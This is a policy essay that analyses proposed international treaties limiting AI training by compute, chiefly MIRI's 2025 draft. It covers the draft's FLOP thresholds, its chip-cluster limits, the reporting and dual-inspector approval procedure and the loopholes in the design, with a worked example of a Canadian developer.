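# Monitoring medium-scale AI training under an international treaty

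## The idea of a treaty with banned, monitored and free AI training

Several proposals for an international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would regulate the training of AI models by size. They would ban the largest computations everywhere and allow the smallest without permission. Those in between would be legal if the developer reported them to an international body and let that body's staff monitor them. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. It contains fifteen draft articles and a commentary. No such treaty is in force, so the design for the middle range is untested.

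### Training runs and how to measure them

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. To train the model, a computer starts with random parameter values, gives the model a stretch of text with the next piece hidden, measures how far off the model's guess is, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this billions or trillions of times. Each piece of text, called a token, is roughly a short word or part of a longer one.

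A training run is a computation of this sort. Scher and colleagues define the term broadly to include anything that optimises a model's parameters, such as the first large training, later fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal adjusts it. Writing a better prompt for a finished model does not count, because it doesn't change the parameters. The breadth matters because a narrow definition would let a developer move most of the work into a stage that the definition didn't cover.

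The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic steps in it, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) The MIRI draft sets its lower threshold at 10^22 FLOP, a one followed by 22 zeros, and its upper threshold at 10^24. Its reference chip, the NVIDIA H100 AI chip, can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, which no chip sustains for long in practice, one H100 would need nearly four months to reach the lower threshold and about 32 years to reach the upper one.

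A rule of thumb connects them to the size of a model:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the computation in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and calculating the corrections takes about four more operations. Finding the model size also requires a ratio of data to parameters, and a common choice is 20 tokens per parameter. Then D = 20N, so C = 120N², and N is the square root of C/120. A run of 10^22 FLOP trains a model of about 9 billion parameters on about 180 billion tokens. A run of 10^24 FLOP trains about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. The model is only ten times as large with a hundred times the computation because the data has to grow in proportion to it.

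Developers often depart from the convention of 20 tokens per parameter. A company that wants a model cheap enough to serve to millions of people may train a small one on far more text. Training the same 9-billion-parameter model on 200 tokens per parameter takes about 10^23 FLOP, ten times as much as training it on 20, so treaty rules based only on parameter count would not distinguish between the two runs.

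The rules for counting training compute also have to address the precision of the numbers. Chips work faster on short, less exact numbers than on long ones, and a developer could try to reduce the official size of a run by switching formats. Under the MIRI draft, the count is either the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the total number of operations in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. This seems to mean that switching to 8-bit numbers would not lower the count.

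### Why count computation at all

Scher and colleagues worry about what AI models can do and would prefer to limit those abilities directly, but they see no way to. Before training, nobody can confidently predict which abilities a new model will have. Testing it afterwards is late because the model already exists, and if merely running it could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. The treaty therefore has to limit something that people can know before training starts.

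Training computation is a suitable, if rough, measure for setting the treaty's thresholds. Developers can calculate it from the planned model and data before training starts. It has also risen together with capability, and the drafters attribute recent advances primarily to increases in it. It requires physical equipment that inspectors can find and count. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft (May 2026) notes that NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and a single firm, ASML, makes the machines needed to fabricate them. Software has no comparable bottleneck. A numerical limit also leaves less room for dispute than a phrase such as "dangerous capabilities". As a precedent, the drafters cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

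Algorithmic progress weakens any fixed limit on training computation. As researchers find better training methods and better data, the same capability takes less computation to produce. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls to a third each year. If that rate held after a treaty came into force, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train at the start would take 10^22 FLOP a little over four years later. An ability that at first required a run at the top of the permitted range would then be within reach of a run that nobody has to report.

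Drafters of such treaties expect to lower the limits as training methods improve, but they cannot do so indefinitely. If the dangerous size of run keeps shrinking, it will eventually fit on ordinary home computers, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. Progress also comes in jumps, when one invention achieves as much as a couple of ordinary years, and there may be little warning. This is why the MIRI draft restricts research into training methods as well as training itself, and why a body in charge of the limits would badly want to know how fast the dangerous size is shrinking.

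### What the middle range is for

The MIRI draft prohibits runs above the ban threshold and leaves those below the reporting threshold free. In the monitored band between the two, a developer must report a run before it begins and needs the approval of American and Chinese inspectors. Training that starts from a finished model, including any model older than the treaty, has a separate, lower ceiling. The treaty's expert staff could make exceptions for particular kinds of work, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, by authorising runs above the ban threshold or presuming approval for runs in the monitored band.

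These rules apply only to training. People could keep using existing models, including many whose training exceeded the ban threshold, partly because some developers have released their models openly and no one can recall the copies.

The monitored band between the two limits keeps medium-scale training legal while keeping the people who set the limits informed. If the treaty had only the upper limit, its staff would have no regular way to learn that a run half the banned size now produces what a banned-size run produced two years earlier. A ban on everything above the lower limit would outlaw training any model much larger than 9 billion parameters, which covers a great deal of useful and so far harmless work.

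For the second purpose, Scher and colleagues expect only that monitoring medium-scale runs would keep the treaty's experts "(somewhat) up to date" with algorithmic progress that happens despite the restrictions on research, and that tests of the resulting models would help in adjusting the thresholds. Monitoring would also help enforce the research restrictions. These runs may use only approved training methods, so an unfamiliar method in a developer's code would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

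The two purposes conflict to some degree. Requiring more documents and longer waits gives inspectors more information but makes legal work less attractive, and nobody can learn much from a band that developers avoid. There is no experience with AI training to show how burdensome the procedure can get before developers start avoiding the band.

### From the 2023 draft to MIRI's

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) set out a treaty text with two thresholds. Miotti wrote it while at the AI company Conjecture, building on an earlier proposal for an international organisation that would oversee a moratorium above a certain amount of computation. The upper threshold, called the Moratorium Threshold, was 10^24 FLOP, the same figure MIRI later chose, and the lower one, the Danger Threshold, was 10^21 FLOP. Miotti called both imperfect proxies for capability,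 expected them to fall as algorithms improved, and provided for a review at least once a year.

Miotti's draft treated the middle range differently. Each state would regulate the developers in that range, who would have to show that they followed suitable safeguards such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. States would report large concentrations of hardware to international authorities, but the draft contains no duty to report individual training runs to a common body, and it left the enforcement agency to later negotiations. Miotti's ban was stricter than MIRI's. It covered possessing and using systems above the upper limit as well as developing them, which on a plain reading would have taken GPT-4, already on the market in 2023, out of service. MIRI's proposal dropped the ban on possession and use but made oversight of the middle range much more intrusive, with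 advance reports, on-site inspectors and model tests.

The proposed treaty is intrusive because MIRI wants to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely. Scher and colleagues argue that present training methods do not let developers choose a model's goals or check them reliably, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would plausibly lead to human extinction, and that a halt may have to last for decades. Experts disagree widely about how likely extinction is. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance would be far more than governments tolerate from, for instance, nuclear power. They also think that people who doubt the extinction argument could support a halt for other reasons, such as the misuse of AI for biological weapons or mass unemployment. They acknowledge drawbacks, including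 lost benefits, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and some risk of helping authoritarian governments.

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council would govern it, at first with only the United States and China as members. The Council would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the actions of the expert staff, called the Coalition Technical Body. The Council would appoint a Director-General to lead this staff, which would receive the reports on training runs, track chips, test models and propose changes to the thresholds. Other states could join the treaty without a seat on the Council, which could later admit more members.

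### Where the politics stand

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. MIRI responded in its summary that many policies lacked political will until shortly before governments adopted them, and that an alarming near miss or public pressure could change this quickly. It also sketched a gradual route in which the United States and China would first renounce AI attacks on critical infrastructure and start tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs in advance. Negotiations on verifiable limits would follow.

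The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but their talks cover much less than such a treaty would. China's commerce ministry said a first dialogue on AI took place as part of the trade consultations of September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' statements were similar, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" wherever Beijing wrote AI. Trump prefers that term for AI in general, so its use does not mean that the talks concern superintelligence in MIRI's sense. As the governments described them, neither the dialogue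 nor the channel involves reporting or limiting training runs.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is about as close as the talks have come to the work of a technical body. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", as Daily Sabah reported in *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips, over Chinese objections.

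The most definite result was an understanding on weapons. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military action. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained publicly how anyone would monitor compliance. A treaty on training would depend on monitoring. In early December the two presidents were about to meet for the fourth time that year, and The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) described slow progress even on a memorandum about preventing accidents between the two militaries.

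Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported. Part of the reason may be psychological. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks more export controls will not end the fear, because it rests on perceived Chinese advantages, many of which are misreported or irrelevant to the most advanced models. If she is right, a wider American lead would not by itself make Washington more willing to sign. The MIRI draft asks for something harder than slowing down while safely ahead, because the United States would lose its lead, which the draft counts among the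 costs of the plan.

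## How the two thresholds are set

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires developers to report those above 10^22. It sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for training that starts from a finished model, which it calls post-training. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need more study. They suggest that a final agreement might leave such figures to annexes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly left the details of nuclear inspections to arrangements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

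### Why 10^24, 10^23 and 10^22

Nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it produces a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues think setting the limit too high would do far more damage than setting it too low, so they base it on existing models that appear safe. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The ban starts a little below all three, which leaves a buffer in case training methods improve.

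The buffer is thin, because the drafters assume that the compute needed to train a model of given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a threefold margin lasts one year and a fivefold margin about a year and a half. A single invention could use up the buffer at once. By one estimate the drafters cite, the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving. But the drafters don't claim that DeepSeek-V3 is close to catastrophic, so the real distance to a dangerous model could be much more than three to five times. Delay also weakens the limit, because the drafters chose 10^24 in 2025 and expect that models trained at the limit would be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time a treaty came into force.

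Arms treaties have set limits below what the parties already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads. The MIRI ban is milder in this respect because it doesn't require anyone to destroy a model.

Post-training has a separate limit because, without one, a developer could download an openly released model that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train and legally spend another 10^24 FLOP improving it. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed that level. Governments cannot recall the openly released ones, but they can stop people from making large changes to them, because such changes require many chips running for a long time.

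The draft gives no derivation for the factor of ten between the two bans, but the DeepSeek models suggest what it would rule out. DeepSeek made R1, which works through a problem at length before answering, by training V3 further. The drafters' figures for the two models differ by about 10^24 FLOP, ten times the post-training limit, though both figures are rounded, so the difference is only a rough guide. Turning an older model like V3 into one like R1 would probably have been illegal, while ordinary fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples would usually stay under the limit. Post-training above 10^22 FLOP also needs a report, so the monitored band for older models runs only from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP.

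Scher and colleagues chose the reporting threshold for more practical reasons. They wanted a number that hobbyists would not cross by accident while training small, permitted models, and reaching 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on equipment that cost half a million dollars in 2025. They add that models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless, though this could change if research continued despite the restrictions.

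### Sixteen chips

The draft also limits hardware. Any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100s must be in a facility that its government has declared to the technical body. The two kinds of limit are meant to work together.

An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, meaning half the peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Each chip then manages about 989 trillion operations per second. Sixteen of them manage 1.58 × 10^16:

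10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

The owner of the largest set of chips allowed outside the declared facilities could reach the reporting threshold in a week but would need two years to reach the ban threshold. The drafters describe the two-year run as "somewhat impractical". With 1,000 H100s, the same run takes less than twelve days, which is why the draft brings clusters of that size under supervision.

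The chip limit makes the main ban slow to break in secret, but it gives much less support to the ban on modifying older models. Sixteen H100s reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so someone with an openly released model and a legal, undeclared cluster could exceed the post-training limit in that time. Lowering the chip limit to 8 H100s, which the drafters mention as a possible revision, would only double the time needed.

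The draft also requires a set of chips to be declared if its memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes, whatever its speed. The memory limit is meant to prevent secret training spread across several small sites. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the machines exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if a network lets them work on the same task. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, so a third in the same building would exceed it.

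Training across distant sites is the weak point. A hundred separate groups of 16 H100s could together perform 10^24 operations in about a week, if they lost no efficiency by working apart. Their network would legally make them one cluster, but each site would look harmless. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites work at Google DeepMind in which distributed training needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously required and produced models of comparable quality. The MIRI draft restricts such research for this reason.

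The threshold of 16 H100s is a compromise. A lower threshold would make secret training slower, but it would also require governments to find even smaller groups of chips, which Scher and colleagues already expect to become quite difficult below about 100 chips. Very few private individuals own more than 16 H100s.

### What counts as an operation, and as a run

Treaties with the same numerical limit can allow different amounts of computation, depending on how they define a FLOP. Miotti defined it in the 2023 treaty as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do much of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and a literal reading of the definition would exclude all of that training. A less literal reading counts operations in proportion to the length of the numbers, so one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones, and Miotti's limit of 10^24 FLOP corresponds to 2 × 10^24 16-bit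 operations.

The MIRI draft counts training operations both as a plain total and as a 16-bit equivalent, and uses the higher figure. It does not spell out the conversion, but its measure of chip capacity multiplies speed by the length of the numbers in bits. If training uses the same convention, an 8-bit operation is worth half a 16-bit one and a 32-bit operation is worth two. Because the higher figure applies, 8-bit operations still count as one each. If they counted as halves, 16 H100s would take two weeks to reach the reporting threshold and four years to reach the ban.

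It is harder to say where one training run ends and the next begins. The draft's broad definition extends to self-play (in which a model improves by competing against itself) and to large searches in which a developer trains many trial versions to find the best settings, but it has no rule for adding successive runs together. Suppose a developer trains a model for slightly less than 10^22 FLOP, stops, and repeats this ninety-nine times. The model has then received nearly 10^24 FLOP of training, but on a literal reading, at least, none of the runs was reportable. The restrictions on research cover training methods designed to evade the thresholds, and an inspector would surely object to such a sequence in a declared facility. Closing the gap in the definition would still be better than depending on an inspector to notice.

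Al Ramiah and colleagues identify the same weakness in proposals to build computation limits into individual chips: an operator could split a large run into pieces that each stay under the cap. They describe a possible remedy from a team led by James Petrie, in which a secure processor beside each chip would attach a record to every intermediate result, showing how much computation had gone into it. Anyone could then trace a finished model back to its random starting values and add up the total. The hardware needs several more years of research, but a treaty could adopt the accounting principle now and count all the computation used on a model since its random start. For models older than the treaty, which may already exceed the ban threshold, the count would have to begin on the day the treaty came into force.

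Adding up runs would not count the computation used to prepare training data. A developer can have a powerful older model write explanations and worked examples, then train a smaller model on them. Writing the examples changes no parameters, so under the draft's definition it isn't part of a training run. The smaller model could gain some abilities of a model trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, even though its official count would include only its own training. The draft lists data generation among the methods that the technical body may regulate, so inspectors could refuse the practice above the reporting threshold, but they would not know about it in runs below the threshold.

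### Rival numbers

Other proposals set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in several of them, including *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The figures below for these two proposals come from that comparison. Both proposals limit the speed of a computing cluster, in FLOP per second, as well as the total computation.

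| Proposal | Reporting or regulation above | Ban above | Limits on cluster speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10^21 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | None |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
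| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | None set | None set (cites 10^25 FLOP as an example) | None set (cites 10^20 FLOP/s as an example) |

The last row differs from Koopmanschap and Barten's published comparison, which lists the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues as proposing a ban at 10^25 FLOP. That paper, which Koopmanschap co-wrote, mentions the figure only as one often cited in regulatory proposals as an initial ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny. Its proposed "Compute Pause Button" would work with any threshold, and the paper does not choose one.

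The speed limits serve the same purpose as MIRI's sixteen-chip threshold, at a larger scale. A cluster at the maximum speed in *A Narrow Path* has the capacity of about 10,000 H100s and would have to run continuously for more than three years to reach the banned total of computation. Aguirre allows clusters ten times as fast, which would reach the same total in under four months. His plan therefore gives inspectors less time to notice a run that is on course to exceed the limit.

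The proposals also treat modifications differently. In *A Narrow Path*, a developer needs a licence for changes that increase a model's capability, however much computation they use. This avoids the problem of adding up small runs, but somebody has to judge in advance whether a change will make the model more capable. MIRI's drafters count computation instead because they think nobody can make that judgement confidently.

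*A Narrow Path* sets its ban a thousand times higher than the treaty that its first author had drafted two years earlier. The growth of the largest models may be part of the explanation, since a ban at 10^24 would have hit far more of the industry in 2025 than in 2023. Better training methods cannot explain the increase, because more efficient training is a reason to lower a limit. The gap is also too large to come from rounding or number formats.

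Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. By the formula C = 6 × N × D, this took almost 4 × 10^25 FLOP. MIRI's treaty would forbid training such a model again, as would a ban at 10^25 FLOP. Under *A Narrow Path* or Aguirre's plan, a developer with a licence could train it, or even a model that used twenty-five times the computation.

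The proposals with high limits therefore depend heavily on licensing. A licence makes sense if an authority can examine a large project, impose conditions and conclude that it is acceptably safe. Scher and colleagues deny that any authority can do this at present, because nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to give an advanced AI the right goals. If they are right, officials licensing a wide range of projects above current models would be approving projects they cannot assess. But their treaty would give up a great deal of useful AI if they are too pessimistic, since the danger may only begin at a hundred or a thousand times the computation.

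Higher limits are easier to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and might miss smaller ones, though this figure rests on a single analysis. At the speed that MIRI assumes, a hidden data centre of that size would reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, 10^25 in twelve days and 10^27 in a little over three years. A ban at 10^27 could therefore still work if satellites missed a fair amount of cheating, but a ban at 10^24 could not. This is why the MIRI treaty needs declarations, sales records and informants to find clusters of a few dozen chips.

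Even the high limits are no longer easy to police if a state works hard at concealment. The same paper says nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden facility of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a facility at the top of that range could perform 10^27 FLOP in about four months. Better training methods would also force the high limits down over time, so a government that prefers 10^27 because it is easy to police would have that advantage only temporarily, unless it also restricts research.

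### How loosely computation tracks capability

One objection to all these numbers is that the same amount of computation can produce very different models. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta's smallest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Both fall inside MIRI's monitored band. The newer model took a little over twice the computation and has less than a twentieth of the parameters, but it is much better at following instructions and answering questions. Most of the improvement came from better data and methods, which a FLOP count doesn't measure.

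The same trend affects what a run in the monitored band could produce today. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. If the compute needed to match a given model has kept falling threefold each year, a developer could match V3 at the end of 2026 with about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the ban threshold. Scher and colleagues described V3 as near the state of the art in August 2025, so the permitted range may already include models that they had meant to exclude. At the same rate, the compute for an equivalent model would fall below the reporting threshold in early 2030. These estimates extrapolate from an average, and the compute needed for some abilities may fall more slowly. The treaty's research restrictions would also be meant to slow the trend.

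The training count also excludes computation spent after training, which models such as OpenAI's o-series use to improve their answers by working longer on each question. New ways of prompting can also make an old model much better at some tasks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge early signs that capability may come to depend less on large training runs. They think their agreement would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon, but that the technical situation could worsen if governments delayed.

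Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that computation measures risk indirectly, but defend it as the most practical measure. The European Union's AI Act and a former US executive order have already adopted it. Like MIRI's drafters, they object that tests of finished models come late, and they add that tests find only the dangers their designers thought of. They therefore give tests a supporting role, using results from a broad set of them to show when the threshold needs to change.

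The paper also considers measuring memory and the connections between chips. A chip that calculates quickly may still train slowly if its memory cannot supply data fast enough, and a large cluster depends on how well its chips are connected. These measures give a better picture of what a system can train, but they vary more and are harder to calculate, so the paper reserves them for follow-up investigations and keeps operation counts as the trigger.

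This defence is stronger for the reporting threshold than for the ban. If a reporting rule catches a harmless model, the developer faces some paperwork and delay, and inspectors can examine the model itself before deciding what to do next. The ban allows no such review unless the technical body grants an exemption. When the count is a poor guide to a model's danger, the ban either prevents a harmless model from being trained or leaves a dangerous one legal. Scher and colleagues accept blocking many harmless models to avoid permitting a few dangerous ones. That is reasonable if one shares their view of superintelligence, but otherwise it gives up a lot for too little.

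## What a developer must report and who approves the run

To see how much paperwork and delay the rules involve, suppose a Canadian company wants to train a language model from scratch to draft and translate hospital letters. It plans to use 10^23 FLOP, ten times the reporting threshold and a tenth of the ban threshold. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 29 billion parameters and learn from about 580 billion tokens. The company owns 128 H100s, eight times the limit for an undeclared cluster, so the chips are already in a facility that Canada has declared. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the training would take nine days. Based on *Tracking large scale AI models*, by the research institute Epoch AI, a run of this size costs at least hundreds of thousands of dollars.

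### The report and the two signatures

Article IV of the MIRI draft requires states to report training runs. The company would give its plans to the Canadian government, which would report the run to the technical body before training started. The report must contain all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total computation. The staff may ask for any other documents about the run, and they may refuse the run solely because they did not get enough access to the data.

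The company would not have to send anyone a copy of the data. Staff would examine it under supervision, either at the training facility or through a secure system approved by the technical body, with their access logged and protections against copying in place. These precautions are for material such as hospital letters. Scher and colleagues mention health information, bank data, classified data and trade secrets.

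Nobody could read all 580 billion tokens of the training data. They come to roughly 430 billion English words, which would take one person more than 3,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. The staff would have to search the text with software and read samples. The code is far shorter, and an expert can learn more from it. The estimate of the computation is the easiest part to check on paper, because the numbers of parameters and tokens follow from the code and data. Multiplying 6 × 29 billion parameters × 580 billion tokens gives almost exactly 10^23 operations.

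Two inspectors, one for the United States and one for China, then decide whether to approve the run. Both must be at the facility in person. They check that the code uses only methods on the technique whitelist. Training cannot begin until both have approved it in writing, and either can refuse or ask for changes. They may not take data or storage devices out of the building.

Developers rarely finish a run as planned. They may adjust the parameters more slowly when the error jumps, return to an earlier saved copy, or remove a faulty batch of text. Waiting for two new signatures each time would make little sense in a nine-day run, so the technical body would approve a set of small changes in advance, and the company would report each one as it made it. The draft has no procedure for a change outside the set, so the company would presumably have to stop and ask for approval.

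While the run is under way, the technical body may monitor it and request checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's parameters. It can also request the finished model. Each copy of the 29-billion-parameter model would take up about 58 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick, so it would be easy to hand over or steal. The Canadian government would have to deliver the copies, because the inspectors may not carry data away. Scher and colleagues leave the details of this monitoring to an annex.

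Further training of the finished model would require a new report only if that training exceeded 10^22 FLOP. If Canada discovered that somebody had started a reportable run without telling anyone, it would have to halt the run and report it. The run could resume only with the technical body's approval.

### The order to pause

The technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The order can cover one run or a class of runs, and it lasts until the technical body considers it safe to continue. The draft does not define "worrisome", and the word is hard to define. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, discusses Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For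 example, a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

Righetti recommends tests whose results would clearly justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon. Such a trial would take much longer than nine days. With 1,000 H100s, the company could finish the run in 28 hours, before anyone had properly tested a checkpoint. An order against a single run would therefore often come too late, and Article IV provides no order against using a model once its training has ended.

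Pausing a class of runs is more useful. If tests of the Canadian model showed that it was unexpectedly good at finding security holes in software, the staff could pause every other run that used the same training method or similar data while they investigated. They would need to define the class precisely, because a pause on all runs above 10^23 FLOP would be simple to apply but would also stop many unrelated projects.

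The United States and China have more power to stop each other's runs before they start than after. A Chinese inspector could prevent an American run from starting. Once it had started, China would need the technical body to order a pause, and the United States could use its seat on the Executive Council to veto the order. The draft has no provision for an inspector to withdraw approval, which makes the first decision more important and gives a nervous inspector a reason to refuse.

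### Unlisted methods as evidence

The draft doesn't include a first whitelist, but its definition of the methods used to create advanced models suggests what one would have to cover, such as the model's architecture, how its parameters are adjusted, how data is selected and generated, and how work is divided among chips. A list of permitted methods is stricter than a list of forbidden ones because it also excludes methods that nobody has invented yet. The Canadian company would pass if it used a standard transformer and familiar training software. But if one of its engineers had found a better order for presenting the training text, the inspectors would have to reject the new method until the technical body added it to the list, even if the company only wanted to save electricity. The treaty tries to slow algorithmic progress, which includes getting the same result with less computation.

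An unlisted method is also evidence that somebody may have broken the restrictions on research. A company is unlikely to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on a training method that nobody has tried, so there were probably earlier experiments, which may have been illegal. Those experiments could have stayed below the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP, but to use the result in a larger legal run, the developer must show the code to inspectors.

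A government with suspicions could ask Canada for an explanation. Canada would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. The technical body could also arrange interviews to ask the researchers who first suggested the method, who tested it and on which machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and think inspectors could follow a significant share of the top researchers.

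A developer might have an innocent reason for using a method that isn't on the whitelist. The people who wrote the whitelist might have missed an old paper describing the method, or two engineers might have combined permitted methods in an unusual way. The boundary between a method and a setting is also unclear. Adjusting the parameters twice as fast changes a setting, but a complicated plan for changing the speed during training might count as a method. A division of the technical body would answer such questions and could change the definitions of restricted research. The first whitelist would have to be long, or inspectors would spend most of their time on false alarms.

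The evidence also comes only from people who show an unlisted method to inspectors. A government with a secret research programme would leave its best discoveries out of any code that foreigners would read. The whitelist would still prevent it from using those discoveries in legal runs above 10^22 FLOP, so it would also need secret chips to use them at that scale. That is a real obstacle, but a clean code review does not show that a country has no secret programme.

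### Exceptions for medicine, vehicles and safety tests

The Canadian company might ask for an exception because its model is for hospitals. The draft allows exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and any other activity that the Director-General considers safe, though either member of the Executive Council can veto them. In the monitored band, an exception creates a presumption of approval, so the staff would normally need a reason to refuse.

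The presumption may help less than the company hopes, because it applies only to approval by the technical body. The two signatures come from inspectors who represent governments, and on a literal reading, either inspector could still refuse. The whitelist rule also has no exemption for medical or other excepted runs.

It is also doubtful that the Canadian model counts as a medical model. Scher and colleagues want to permit research on specific applications, including medical diagnosis and drug discovery, if it doesn't advance general abilities. A model trained only on X-rays would clearly qualify. The Canadian model would have to learn from a huge amount of ordinary text to write fluent letters in several languages, because no collection of hospital letters comes close to 580 billion tokens. The result would be a general language model with extra medical knowledge. The staff could see this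 from the data, so even developers who expect an exception should have to file a full report. Without that requirement, companies would soon describe many projects as medical.

Some safety evaluations might need an exception to the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. Testers sometimes have to train a model further to find out what a malicious user could turn it into, and a serious attempt with a large model that is older than the treaty might exceed the limit. An exception could leave the testers with a more dangerous model than anybody else could legally make, so this work would need closer supervision than most runs in the monitored band.

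### Permission from two governments

The procedure is a permit system, since two rival governments must both consent to a run above the "Monitored Threshold". The name understates how restrictive this is, but Scher and colleagues do not really hide it. They write that runs in the band "must be approved and monitored".

The more serious problem is that little constrains a refusal. Article IV has no list of permitted grounds, no deadline and no appeal of its own. Canada could take a refusal to the Executive Council under the general dispute procedure, but the Council decides by consensus, so the government whose inspector had refused could block any decision in the company's favour. The United States and China could at least retaliate against each other's runs, but Canada would have no inspector and so no signature to withhold. A government could withhold its signature to gain an advantage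 in an unrelated trade dispute. If that happened often, companies would keep their runs below 10^22 FLOP and the technical body would learn much less.

The case for prior approval depends on how dangerous one thinks a run in this range could be. A developer refused approval before training loses only time and money, but once the model is finished, somebody could copy it. Scholefield and colleagues note that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has said that present tests cannot certify a system as safe. A treaty that waited for test results would have to accept this uncertainty. An inspector who can refuse a run also gives the United States and China more assurance than a report from an international staff, which matters because Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to suspect each other of cheating.

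Constant supervision of private businesses has domestic precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without government inspectors present. But those inspectors work for the country's own government and apply its laws, and a company that disagrees with them can usually go to a domestic court. A rival state's inspector in a Canadian data centre would be a much greater intrusion.

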